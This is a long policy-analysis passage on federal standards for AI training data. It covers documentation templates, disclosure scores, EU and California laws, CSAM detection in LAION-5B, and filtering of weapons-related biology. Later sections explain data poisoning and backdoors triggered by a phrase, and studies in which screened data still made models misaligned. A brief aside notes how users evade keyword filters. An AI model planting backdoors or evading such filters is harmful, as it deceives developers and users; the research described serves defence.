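The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit that employs Winecoff and Bogen, wanted the draft to cover more. It mainly criticised the draft for excluding whole systems, according to *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, a summary by CADE, a project for civil society groups. CDT argued that many of the most serious risks come from interactions between components, and pointed out that its own research had found several frameworks for documenting systems. NIST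 still left systems to future work. The two seem to agree that research on systems is at an early stage, but disagree about whether to wait for more research before setting a standard.

CDT had more success with smaller requests. It wanted developers to distinguish pretraining data from fine-tuning data. During pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns from huge amounts of text, and in fine-tuning developers adjust its behaviour with smaller sets of examples. The 2026 model profile recommends that developers state the stage at which they used each dataset. CDT also thought the outline covered governance too thinly, and the draft now recommends a governance field for both datasets and models.

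The new templates also omit CDT's request that developers disclose whether their training data overlap with the datasets used to test their models, since overlap can inflate the scores. A developer could mention this under evaluation, but the profile has no entry for it.

NIST also met a group of companies through Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of businesses, researchers and advocacy groups. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) reports support for profiles, because the useful level of detail differs greatly between, for example, a bank and a film studio. Participants also asked for mock templates and examples in plain language. The July draft has no completed example, and NIST asked reviewers what kind would help. Examples would be especially useful because the draft gives companies wide freedom to decide what counts as an adequate entry.

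### How much developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on disclosure. It is the third edition of a project that scores the developers of large general-purpose models on how much they reveal. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators include whether a company discloses the size of its training data. A company gets a point for each piece of information it makes public, whether or not it is flattering.

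The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them, each on its main model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company could contest its score before publication.

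Companies disclosed very little about their data. Five indicators cover its basic properties: size, mix of languages, mix of subjects, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether the description would let someone rebuild it. Companies earned an average of 15% of the points on these indicators, and eight of the 13 earned none, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Five disclosed the size of their data. On the 12 indicators about how companies acquired their data, the average was 31%, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed.

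IBM received every point on both subjects, which raises the averages considerably. Without IBM, the average falls to about 8% for data properties and 25% for acquisition. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose all of this and stay in business, but disclosure may not be as easy for companies that don't sell mainly to other businesses, as IBM does. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, found that the four companies with mainly business customers earned about five times as many points as the others on the resources behind their models, including data. Wan and colleagues also cite copyright lawsuits as a reason for developers not to disclose their sources.

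The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. But some companies also withdrew information they had previously published, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

NIST's draft would do little to raise the lowest scores. Its default dataset profile requires none of the five facts about data properties, so a company could score zero on all five and still conform. The draft could help more with the format of what companies already choose to publish. It might also raise expectations among business customers, who can ask a supplier why it left the recommended fields empty.

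### Two laws on training data

The European Union and California require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

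California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI that a developer has released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and that Californians can use. The developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers 12 subjects. These include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, any copyrighted material or personal information, and any cleaning of the data. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices. AB 2013 exempts a few kinds of system, such as those that only federal agencies can use for national security or defence.

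Suppose a chatbot developer had crawled the 9,000 forums itself. The EU template would require it to list the top 10% of the internet domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each, which would be 900 forums if it had crawled nothing else. It would also have to give the crawl period and describe in general terms how it avoided or removed illegal content. It could give the total size of its text as a broad range, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

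California would not require the developer to list domains, and the developer might be able to describe its source simply as public discussion forums. But it would have to state whether the data included personal information, and the law doesn't limit this to information the developer knows about. It would also have to state whether it had cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose, although a general answer might be enough.

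The EU and California laws both require facts that NIST's default profile lets a provider omit. The EU template is much more precise about websites, and it is the only one of the three texts that requires a description of measures against illegal content. California's law has the most direct question about personal information. Both laws accept summaries, which protects trade secrets to some extent, and neither law's documentation duty requires a developer to remove anything.

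The bill on documenting models that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 is milder. It would require NIST to run a pilot programme but would place no duty on developers, because the programme would develop only voluntary resources, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). NIST published its own draft the following month without waiting for the bill, so the bill would mainly make it harder for the agency to drop the work.

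## Standards for keeping child sexual abuse images out of training data

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case for a content standard. Most dangerous data have some legitimate use; chemists, for example, need to know which compounds are poisonous. But it is a crime for an AI company to keep a photograph of a child being sexually abused, whatever the purpose. The law is less uniform on images generated entirely by AI, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explores a divide between American and British law on them.

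A mandatory rule already bans real images of child sexual abuse, so NIST doesn't need to write one. Developers lack a standard for how to search for these images among billions of others, and how thoroughly to search before they train a model on the rest.

### Hash lists and classifiers

Hash matching checks a developer's images against a list of known abuse images. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file and can use to identify it. Child protection organisations compute hashes of images that their analysts have confirmed as abuse, and they share the hashes instead of the images. A developer can then check its files for matches without anyone looking at them.

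A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, so it misses a copy saved at slightly lower quality. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes little when a picture is resized or brightened, so it catches more copies but occasionally matches two unrelated pictures.

Neither kind finds an image that nobody has confirmed and listed. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that a similar tool, which border officers use to scan travellers' phones, misses new abuse images that aren't yet in the police database.

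A classifier is a model that has learned from examples to estimate how likely an image is to show abuse, so it can find new images. But in a very large dataset, even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose a dataset has five billion images, of which 2,000 show abuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will find 1,800, miss 200 and raise about five million false alarms. Only about one in 2,800 flagged images will show abuse.

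The effect of false alarms depends on what the developer does with the flagged images. Deleting them all would remove only 0.1% of the dataset, though it might remove a large share of the images on some subjects, such as children's skin diseases. Checking each one for ten seconds would take almost 14,000 hours and require staff to look at suspected child abuse. Reporting them all unchecked would overwhelm the people who investigate real cases. Classifiers are therefore much better suited to deciding what to delete than what to report.

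Classifiers also need training data. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found abuse images in the dataset behind NudeNet, a nudity classifier. Of 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet that C3P sampled, 29 relied on the classifier or model and 13 used the dataset.

Britain's Ofcom has finalised rules that would require large platforms to look for previously unseen abuse images in public posts, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, but they cover what users share, not what developers train on.

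### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B from a public crawl of the web. The dataset has about 5.8 billion entries, each with a link to an image, a caption and scores, including one for how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. It contains no images, so anyone training a model on it has to download them from the links. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators.

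LAION had tried to filter out illegal content with a classifier and keywords. But people had long said that there was abuse material in the dataset, and Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, was the first to measure it. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the work in Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). It went roughly as follows:

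1. Thiel's team took the links that LAION's own scores rated most likely to be explicit and sent them to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's service fetched each image and compared it with known abuse images.
2. The team passed the matches to C3P, whose analysts are allowed to view such material, so that they could weed out mistakes.
3. Starting from the confirmed images, the team searched the dataset for others with similar content, and sent those to PhotoDNA too. In one segment, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches led to 2,773 further results.
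4. For images that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent the most suspicious ones to C3P.
5. Finally, it compared cryptographic hashes in the dataset's records with a list from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such material.

The researchers viewed no abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They also had to choose which links to check. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five links a second by default, and at that rate five billion would take almost 32 years.

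Gizmodo reported that the study found 3,226 suspected instances, while Stanford validated 1,008 working links as "CSAM" or "likely CSAM", or about one in 5.8 million. Both totals probably understate the problem, since about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead and a model might have learned from those images before they disappeared. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true figure could be two to five times what the team had found.

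The study doesn't establish how much these images contributed to any model's ability to produce new ones. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Thiel partly blamed the presence of both adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children, which a model can combine. Developers still have good reason to remove the abuse images, because keeping them is illegal and the children in them are real.

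Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its dataset. He suspected that other companies' data had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders can't check data that a company keeps private.

### The cleaned release

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports obtaining 16.2 million hashes from C3P and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and more from Thiel. It compared these with hashes it had stored for its own images in early 2023, so it didn't have to open any suspect links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 Stanford had found.

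Anyone who compared the old and new versions of the dataset could see which links had been removed, and Thiel had worried that such a comparison would show people where to find the abuse images. LAION therefore removed far more than it needed to. It dropped about 65 million entries that had a very high score for explicit content and suspicious words in their text, so only about one deleted link in 29,000 was on the hash lists. The larger deletion may also have removed some abuse images that nobody had listed. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries, including most sexual content of any kind.

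LAION goes too far in calling 2,236 an upper bound and saying it refutes claims that the dataset linked to many thousands of abuse images. The count covers only links that the hash lists could detect, and the lists did not include images still unknown in July 2024. The lists from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation also used cryptographic hashes, which can't recognise a known image once it has been resized. However, many of the 2,236 links were probably dead, as LAION points out.

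No developer can prove that a dataset of billions of scraped images contains no child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but an auditor could test a developer's claim that it checked every image against specified lists of known CSAM on a given date and removed the matches. A content standard could require this check and specify the type of hash and how often to repeat the check as the lists grow. Stanford and LAION both recommend that anyone building such a dataset check it against known lists, but NIST's draft documentation template only recommends that a provider describe its filtering.

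### NIST's survey

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024) is NIST's main publication on AI and child sexual abuse material, though most of it is about how to tell whether AI made a piece of content. NIST wrote it to carry out President Biden's executive order.

One approach is to record where the content came from. A generator can hide a watermark in the pixels of an image or the choice of words in a text, or attach metadata, a separate record of the content's origin that the software can sign to show it is genuine. The other approach is to examine the content afterwards for these marks or for traces that AI tends to leave. People can often remove watermarks and metadata. Detectors work best on output from the generators they were trained on, and they sometimes misclassify human work as AI-generated. Teachers have wrongly accused students of cheating because of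 text detectors' results.

NIST surveys these methods without requiring any of them. It explains that researchers haven't fully examined how well many of them work, that most may be years from widespread use on mobile devices, and that the value of each depends on where and how people use it. Those are good reasons not to require watermarks, but much weaker reasons not to require hash matching, which social media platforms already use routinely to find known abuse images.

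Yet NIST is just as tentative about CSAM. Its advice on training data is that developers "could" train classifiers on confirmed abuse images, exclude websites known to host them, or use only vetted sources such as licensed stock photographs, though these may not provide enough images for a large model. This part of the survey cites Stanford's investigation but doesn't mention checking training images against hash lists, one of Stanford's main recommendations. It links to several tools, including NudeNet.

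NIST is better at explaining what can go wrong. Classifiers learn from human judgements, and NIST cites a study in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls. A filter trained on such judgements might miss abuse of Black girls more often. NIST also warns that removing every abuse image may not be enough, because a model can combine innocent pictures of children with sexual pictures of adults. A filtering rule to prevent this is hard to write. NIST leaves open, for example, how a filter should treat a photograph of a toddler in a bathing suit, which is harmless in a family album.

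The survey therefore also covers safeguards that work after training. A developer can block requests that contain certain words or that a classifier finds suspicious. Users get around word lists by putting extra characters between words or using unlisted phrases, and people who run open-source models at home can often bypass the filter. The developer can also check each image before the user sees it, but companies publish little about how they train these output filters or what the filters block.

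If an AI-generated abuse image circulates online, a child protection organisation can add its hash to a shared list, as NCMEC has begun to do. This can slow the image's spread across platforms but doesn't prevent anyone from making another. The lists also need protection, because AI can reconstruct pictures from some perceptual hashes.

Watermarks and metadata might help investigators distinguish a real child in danger from an invented one. But an offender could add a false "AI-generated" mark to a real photograph so that the police give it less attention. Labels also do little to help a real child whose face is used in a generated image.

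NIST's last suggestion is that developers test, before releasing a model, whether it will produce abuse images. This is the step most likely to expose them to criminal liability.

### When looking is a crime

In the United States it is generally illegal to produce, possess or access child sexual abuse material, or attempt to do so. A tester who asks a model for an abuse image might therefore commit a crime if the model produces one, and perhaps even if it does not. NIST noted in 2024 that companies had no legal immunity for such tests.

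It suggests getting around the problem by testing separately whether a model can produce adult sexual images, whether it can produce realistic pictures of children, and whether it is good at combining other ideas. A model that can do all three can probably make abuse images too, but NIST says researchers are still working out how far this inference holds. This method also can't show whether a filter designed to block abuse images works.

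Searching a dataset for these images is also legally risky. Thiel told Hendrix that people who came across suspicious material in LAION-5B weren't legally allowed to search for more, and would have had to report what they found. He also thought nobody was quite sure how the law applied to a thousand illegal images among almost six billion, since legislators had in mind people who collect such images on purpose. Stanford avoided the problem by having Microsoft fetch the images and C3P view them, but not every developer has partners like these.

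This gives companies a bad incentive not to scan their data. A company that scans may learn that it has been committing a crime, and will have created the evidence, when it could have said that it didn't know if it had never looked.

### The PROACTIV bill

The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* is meant to change this incentive. Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2025 as S. 2381. It would give NIST a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting child pornography (the statutory term) in training data. NIST would work with bodies such as NCMEC and the Department of Justice on the framework, and the National Science Foundation would support research on better methods.

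The framework would apply to AI developers and to companies that specialise in preparing training data. It would cover only datasets collected for training with automated crawlers or scrapers, such as LAION-5B. It would not cover libraries of licensed photographs or collections put together by hand.

Nobody would have to follow the framework. Those who did would get protection from lawsuits over their detecting, removing or reporting of the material, and courts would have to dismiss such cases promptly. The protection would not apply to a developer or data company that:

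- engaged in intentional misconduct;
- acted with actual malice, gross negligence or reckless disregard of a substantial risk of injury;
- broke the federal law against sexually exploiting children to produce images.

Existing duties to report CSAM would not change. *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), from Senator Cornyn's office, says the protection is meant to avoid punishing companies that act in good faith and handle the material by accident. There is a good case for the protection, since a company's lawyers might otherwise advise against scanning at all.

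But the protection would make it harder for victims to sue. Suppose a company follows the framework when scanning its data, and an employee then carelessly leaves the flagged images on a shared drive. A woman whose childhood abuse is in those images could sue only if she showed that the company had departed from the framework or had been at least grossly negligent, not just careless. Her case would depend on how detailed NIST had made the framework, which companies would have reason to want short and easy. The bill also doesn't provide for audits, so a court might be the first outsider to check whether the company had followed the framework.

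The protection may also be too narrow to solve the original problem. The bill rules out any "cause of action", which ordinarily means a civil claim, so it doesn't clearly prevent a criminal prosecution for possession. It covers the search and what follows from it, but apparently not the original scraping or any training on the images. This limit is better for victims but less reassuring to companies worried about liability. The bill doesn't mention testing models. It also wouldn't protect independent researchers who neither sell AI nor prepare training data, although such researchers found the images in LAION-5B.

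In July 2026, a year after the bill's introduction, the legislative tracker PolicySoup still showed it with the Senate Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Authorised testers in Britain

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or exposed them to serious risk if they tried, so they couldn't verify that their safeguards worked. The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, allows ministers to create a defence for testers they have authorised. These are likely to be technology companies and child safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

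Before the Act protects any tester, ministers must make regulations, get both Houses of Parliament to approve them, and then authorise particular people or organisations. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The defence can also extend to tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

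This gives the government more control than the American bill would. Under PROACTIV, a company would decide for itself whether it had followed the framework, and might have to prove it only after being sued. A British tester needs permission first. That should keep out people who would use "testing" as an excuse, but it could delay a small developer whose model is ready for release.

Testing is also optional in Britain. Campaigners wanted mandatory safeguards, as Digital Watch reported in *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, but the testing provision only makes it possible to test lawfully. It also doesn't clearly allow a developer to search its training data, such as a set of five billion photographs, because the memorandum defines testing as finding out whether a technology has been made, or could be used, to create prohibited material. The American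 bill would cover that search but not testing the finished model, so a developer that wanted to do both would need something like each country's law.

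## Standards for other harmful content in training data

Most of the other material that people want to keep out of training data is legal to own, and much of it is useful. To find child sexual abuse images, developers can rely on a definition in criminal law and on lists of confirmed examples, but they have neither for virology papers, skewed sets of photographs or strangers' phone numbers. NIST asks developers to consider all three, but it hasn't specified how much of each is too much or how to search for it.

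### Why lawful material is harder

Virologists publish studies of how viruses evade antibodies because vaccine designers need them, but the same studies could help someone defeat a vaccine. Federal law makes it a crime to teach people to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends them to use it for violence, but a journal may publish the underlying chemistry. The legal distinction depends on the teacher's intent, which a filter can't determine from the text.

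Bias is usually a fault in a whole collection, so there may be no bad item to delete. One photograph of a male surgeon is harmless, but a model trained on 10,000 photographs of surgeons, 9,500 of them men, will probably draw a man when asked for a surgeon. The right proportion also depends on the model's use. A children's publisher may want women in half the pictures, while a historian illustrating a hospital in 1950 would not.

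Whether personal data are harmful depends on where they appear. A plumber wants strangers to see the phone number on her website, but not the same number in a post about her illness, and a collection of forum posts like Marlow's TownTalk would contain both. Deleting such details doesn't fully solve the problem. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI companion to the original framework, warns that a model can correctly infer private facts that were never in its training data by combining information from different sources.

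In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the hope that a developer will train a model on it and the model will then misbehave. The model may misbehave only when a user types a certain phrase, and this kind of hidden trigger is called a backdoor. A developer loses nothing by deleting poisoned data, but attackers try to make it look ordinary. To recognise the attack, the developer may have to know who wrote a record or how it affects a model.

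### What NIST recommends

The companion on generative AI contains more than 200 suggested actions in twelve categories of risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Only a few concern the contents of training data. They suggest that developers:

- write policies on collecting and keeping data that take account of weapons information, illegal or dangerous content, hacking, bias and leaks of personal information;
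- document how they select and process the data, "to the extent possible";
- assess whether the data contain harmful bias, privacy violations, obscenity, extremism, violence or information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how much;
- measure how complete and balanced the data are, and how well they cover different groups of people;
- take "reasonable measures" to review the data for CBRN information and other people's intellectual property, and "where appropriate, remove it".

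The last of these is the most direct instruction to delete anything, and NIST put it under a heading about resources from third parties. The companion doesn't define CBRN information for this purpose, so one developer could delete every page that mentions nerve agents while another kept all its chemistry textbooks, and both could call their measures reasonable. NIST also tells developers to set minimum thresholds for approving a model's release, but it lets them choose the figures and suggests none for training data.

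The companion also lists hate speech filtering among the possible sources of bias that developers should review. This is sensible, because a filter that deletes every page containing a racial slur will also delete memoirs and histories by the people the slur was used against. But NIST suggests that developers look for extremist material in their data without helping them decide which pages to keep if they find any.

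The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of a guideline on deliberate misuse, goes further on biology. It covers large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. An appendix gives examples of safeguards, one of which is to filter out training data that could make misuse more likely, "such as biological sequence data". Read literally, that includes the genomes of wheat and baker's yeast. A later appendix suggests a narrower target, viral and toxin data, and gives three reasons why filtering may disappoint:

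- a model may become good at tasks involving a dangerous agent by learning about other parts of biology;
- a thief who steals the model can train it further on the missing data;
- researchers with good reasons to use the removed knowledge may find the model less helpful.

The draft also recommends that developers publish, "when possible", their criteria for filtering data. It excludes small specialised models, although some of these are trained directly on biological sequences, and filtering such data may matter most for them.

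This guideline appears never to have been finished. Comments on the updated draft closed on March 15, 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft cites President Biden's executive order as part of its basis, but President Trump revoked that order the month the draft came out. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guideline as active as of August 2025, but the three recent institute publications that NIST listed in March 2026 were all on other subjects. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, responded to the first draft by asking the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it couldn't offer technical guidance on carrying them out.

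NIST did finish its guidance on planted data. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) added the practice of confirming the integrity of data before training on it to NIST's framework for secure software. They give high priority to analysing data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering. They also say developers should protect their data from unauthorised changes, verify the origin of any dataset they acquire, and record which data have no known origin. An auditor could check that record fairly easily, but would find it much harder to check whether a developer has looked for signs of poisoning, because Booth and colleagues list methods from anomaly detection to fact-checking without saying which to use or how many attacks they should catch.

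Booth and colleagues recommend treating a model almost as a copy of its training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients' records, it should consider restricting access to the model to staff who are already allowed to see those records. This could protect patients even when nobody can remove every private detail. But Booth and colleagues describe their text as "not a checklist" and leave most data management outside its scope.

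| Content | What NIST recommends | What a developer would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related science | Review the data and remove CBRN information "where appropriate"; consider filtering viral and toxin data | Which facts are dangerous, and how many a filter may miss |
| Biased data | Measure balance, completeness and coverage of groups | What proportions are acceptable |
| Personal data | Assess privacy violations; set policies for collecting and keeping data | How to search, and what to do with the results |
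| Planted data | Look for signs of poisoning; track origins | Which test to use, and what to do about data of unknown origin |

### Does filtering work?

The best public evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether filtering training data could keep a language model from learning biology relevant to weapons. The paper focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers usually make a model safer after its main training, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests, but attackers can undo existing safeguards of this kind with at most a few hundred steps of further training. A model that never learned the facts should be harder to corrupt in this way.

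The filter had two stages. First, software searched each document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training set had too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then classify the rest by their content. The whole filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

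O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They trained one on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For another version, they used the classifier in the final phase and deleted only 5.0% of the documents, because the classifier cleared almost half of those flagged.

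They then gave the models multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The filtered models did badly on these questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing material, more than ten times what the best existing safeguards could withstand.

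This is strong evidence that filtering can work, but the conditions were favourable. The word list came from papers collected by the same project that wrote the test questions, so the filter was well matched to the test. A developer facing a new kind of danger would have no such collection. The models were also too small to fall under the institute's draft, which covers those with at least tens of billions of parameters. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

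The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Many chatbots now search the web, so filtering their training data needs to be combined with controls on what they retrieve. O'Brien and colleagues found that another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this problem. None of the defences they tested held up against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

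Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, got a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about CBRN weapons from training data, then trained models on the rest. Filtering removed about a third of the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge and preserved their useful abilities. Because filtering can leave much of this knowledge in place, a standard that required only "filtering" could allow very different levels of protection.

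Filtering may be less durable in models that learn from DNA instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting the sequences of viruses it hadn't seen, although it did only slightly better than chance on one test of more worrying knowledge. Many viral genomes are public, so leaving them out of the training data mainly delays someone with the skill to add them back.

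### Grading biological data by risk

Most viral data is harmless and already public, so deleting all of it would be a crude answer. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes sorting biological data into five levels of risk, much as laboratories sort germs into biosafety levels. Most data would stay open, and scientists could still work with the most dangerous data under access controls.

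The U.S. AI Safety Institute had already tried something similar for the abilities of models, sorting them into categories by their legitimate uses and potential for misuse. It judged that help with reviewing scientific literature has many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse, and suggested basic identity checks for users. It considered both the benefits and the possible harm greater for help with laboratory work, and suggested requiring proof that users belong to an institution. It saw very few legitimate uses for help with spreading a chemical or biological agent, and suggested very tight restrictions.

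Data is harder to grade than abilities, because one dataset can support several abilities. The table of bird flu mutations that could help someone make the virus more contagious would also help a health agency decide which wild strains to watch. But a table like this is a good candidate for control, because only a few laboratories can produce the measurements, they are expensive, and a model can't easily infer them from textbooks. A rule for new experiments of this sort would affect far fewer people than a rule for everything on the web that mentions influenza.

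Grades would do little about data that people have already copied. They would also need regular review, because two datasets that each deserve a low grade might be dangerous together. Whoever assigns the grades would have to avoid publishing a guide that helps terrorists find the most dangerous datasets.

### What a screen can miss

Filters can identify biology content by its subject, but some training data can harm a model without containing anything that a reviewer would object to. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers didn't want. Passing a screen therefore doesn't prove that data are safe, particularly if someone is trying to get past it. The study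 was a deliberate stress test, so it doesn't show that ordinary web pages often have this effect.

A month later, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found a different problem in small models. Some poisoned data had little effect alone but created a hidden backdoor once the researchers added clean data that contrasted with it, even though a large amount of clean data might be expected to dilute the poison.

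A standard that inspects items one at a time can miss harm that arises from combinations of items, and removing bad items may not reduce harm. Pharmacists check a whole prescription for a similar reason, since two drugs that are each safe can be dangerous together. Nobody can check five billion documents for every possible interaction, but a standard could allow for the problem in a few ways.

It shouldn't treat a low percentage of suspicious records as a pass mark, since Clarke and colleagues' result means a small share of poisoned data can matter more in one mixture than in another. It also shouldn't accept a certificate for one dataset as covering a whole training set. Marlow could screen TownTalk carefully but wouldn't know what its customers would mix with it. The company that trains the model would have to screen the combined data and then test the result.

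Keeping records of which data went into each stage of training would also help. If a model later misbehaves, its developer can search the data for the cause, as Booth and colleagues point out. Retraining the model without a suspect batch would give better evidence than rereading the batch, though retraining a large model could be extremely expensive.

Screening is still worth doing. Filtering out known weapons material gives a developer some protection against people who want to extract it from the model, and screening for poisoned data makes attackers do extra work to disguise it.

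### The case for a federal content standard

An argument for a federal standard on lawful but dangerous training data could run as follows:

1. Some lawful data give models dangerous abilities that they would otherwise lack.
2. Developers can find and remove these data without losing much of value.
3. Removing them protects the public in ways that safeguards on the finished model can't.
4. Too few developers will do this well without a common standard.
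5. The federal government is in the best position to write one.

The filtering experiments support the claim that dangerous abilities depend partly on particular data, at least for small models and biological knowledge. They offer much less support for a standard on violence or extremism. A model trained without extremist pamphlets may still be able to write one if a user describes the ideas, because it has learned to write persuasively from other text.

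O'Brien and colleagues' models kept the abilities unrelated to the filtered data, but scientists are more likely to miss the related ones. A hospital laboratory investigating an outbreak needs a model that can answer questions about pathogens, and a keyword filter that deletes one document in twelve will remove a lot of ordinary medicine. This loss of useful knowledge is the strongest scientific objection to a broad standard. Developers could partly address it by offering a filtered model to the public and a fuller one to approved researchers, but they would then have to decide whom to approve and keep the fuller model secure.

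Filtering adds the most protection to open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own computers can detect and block suspicious requests and add safeguards after release, but it can't do this for copies that other people run on their own computers. A standard might therefore be stricter for developers that plan to publish their models' parameters, though these are also the models that academic scientists can most easily study and adapt.

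There is less evidence on what developers would do without a standard. They pay for filtering while the public gets most of the benefit, and a company that filters may lose customers in biology to one that doesn't. But Anthropic has studied filtering though no law requires it to. Developers disclose so little about their data that outsiders can't tell how many filter it or how well. It would make sense for regulators to require developers to describe their filtering before requiring a particular filter, since regulators would then have some idea of what companies already do.

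The government has knowledge that companies lack. The institute's draft points out that federal agencies hold sensitive information about past incidents and potential attackers. A company that guesses which facts are dangerous may remove the famous ones and leave in an obscure detail that matters more. But an agency can't put a list of dangerous facts in a public standard without also giving it to potential attackers. It would have to share the list with a limited group of developers, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the list was sensible.

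Free speech is a more serious obstacle if the standard becomes mandatory. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech when it struck down a Vermont law on the use of pharmacy records. Courts haven't settled how far this protects training a model on lawful text. A narrow rule on instructions for making pathogens more dangerous would have a better chance of surviving a challenge than a rule against "extremism", because the government could point to a grave and specific harm. A voluntary standard raises fewer problems, but officials can't threaten companies into following it, because the Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

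Even a voluntary federal standard would give whoever runs the government some influence over what models learn. The 2024 companion treats false and misleading information as a risk, while the AI Action Plan calls for removing misinformation from the main risk framework. An agency that recommended filtering misinformation under one president might recommend filtering something else under the next, and a developer that followed both recommendations would have a model shaped by two sets of political views.

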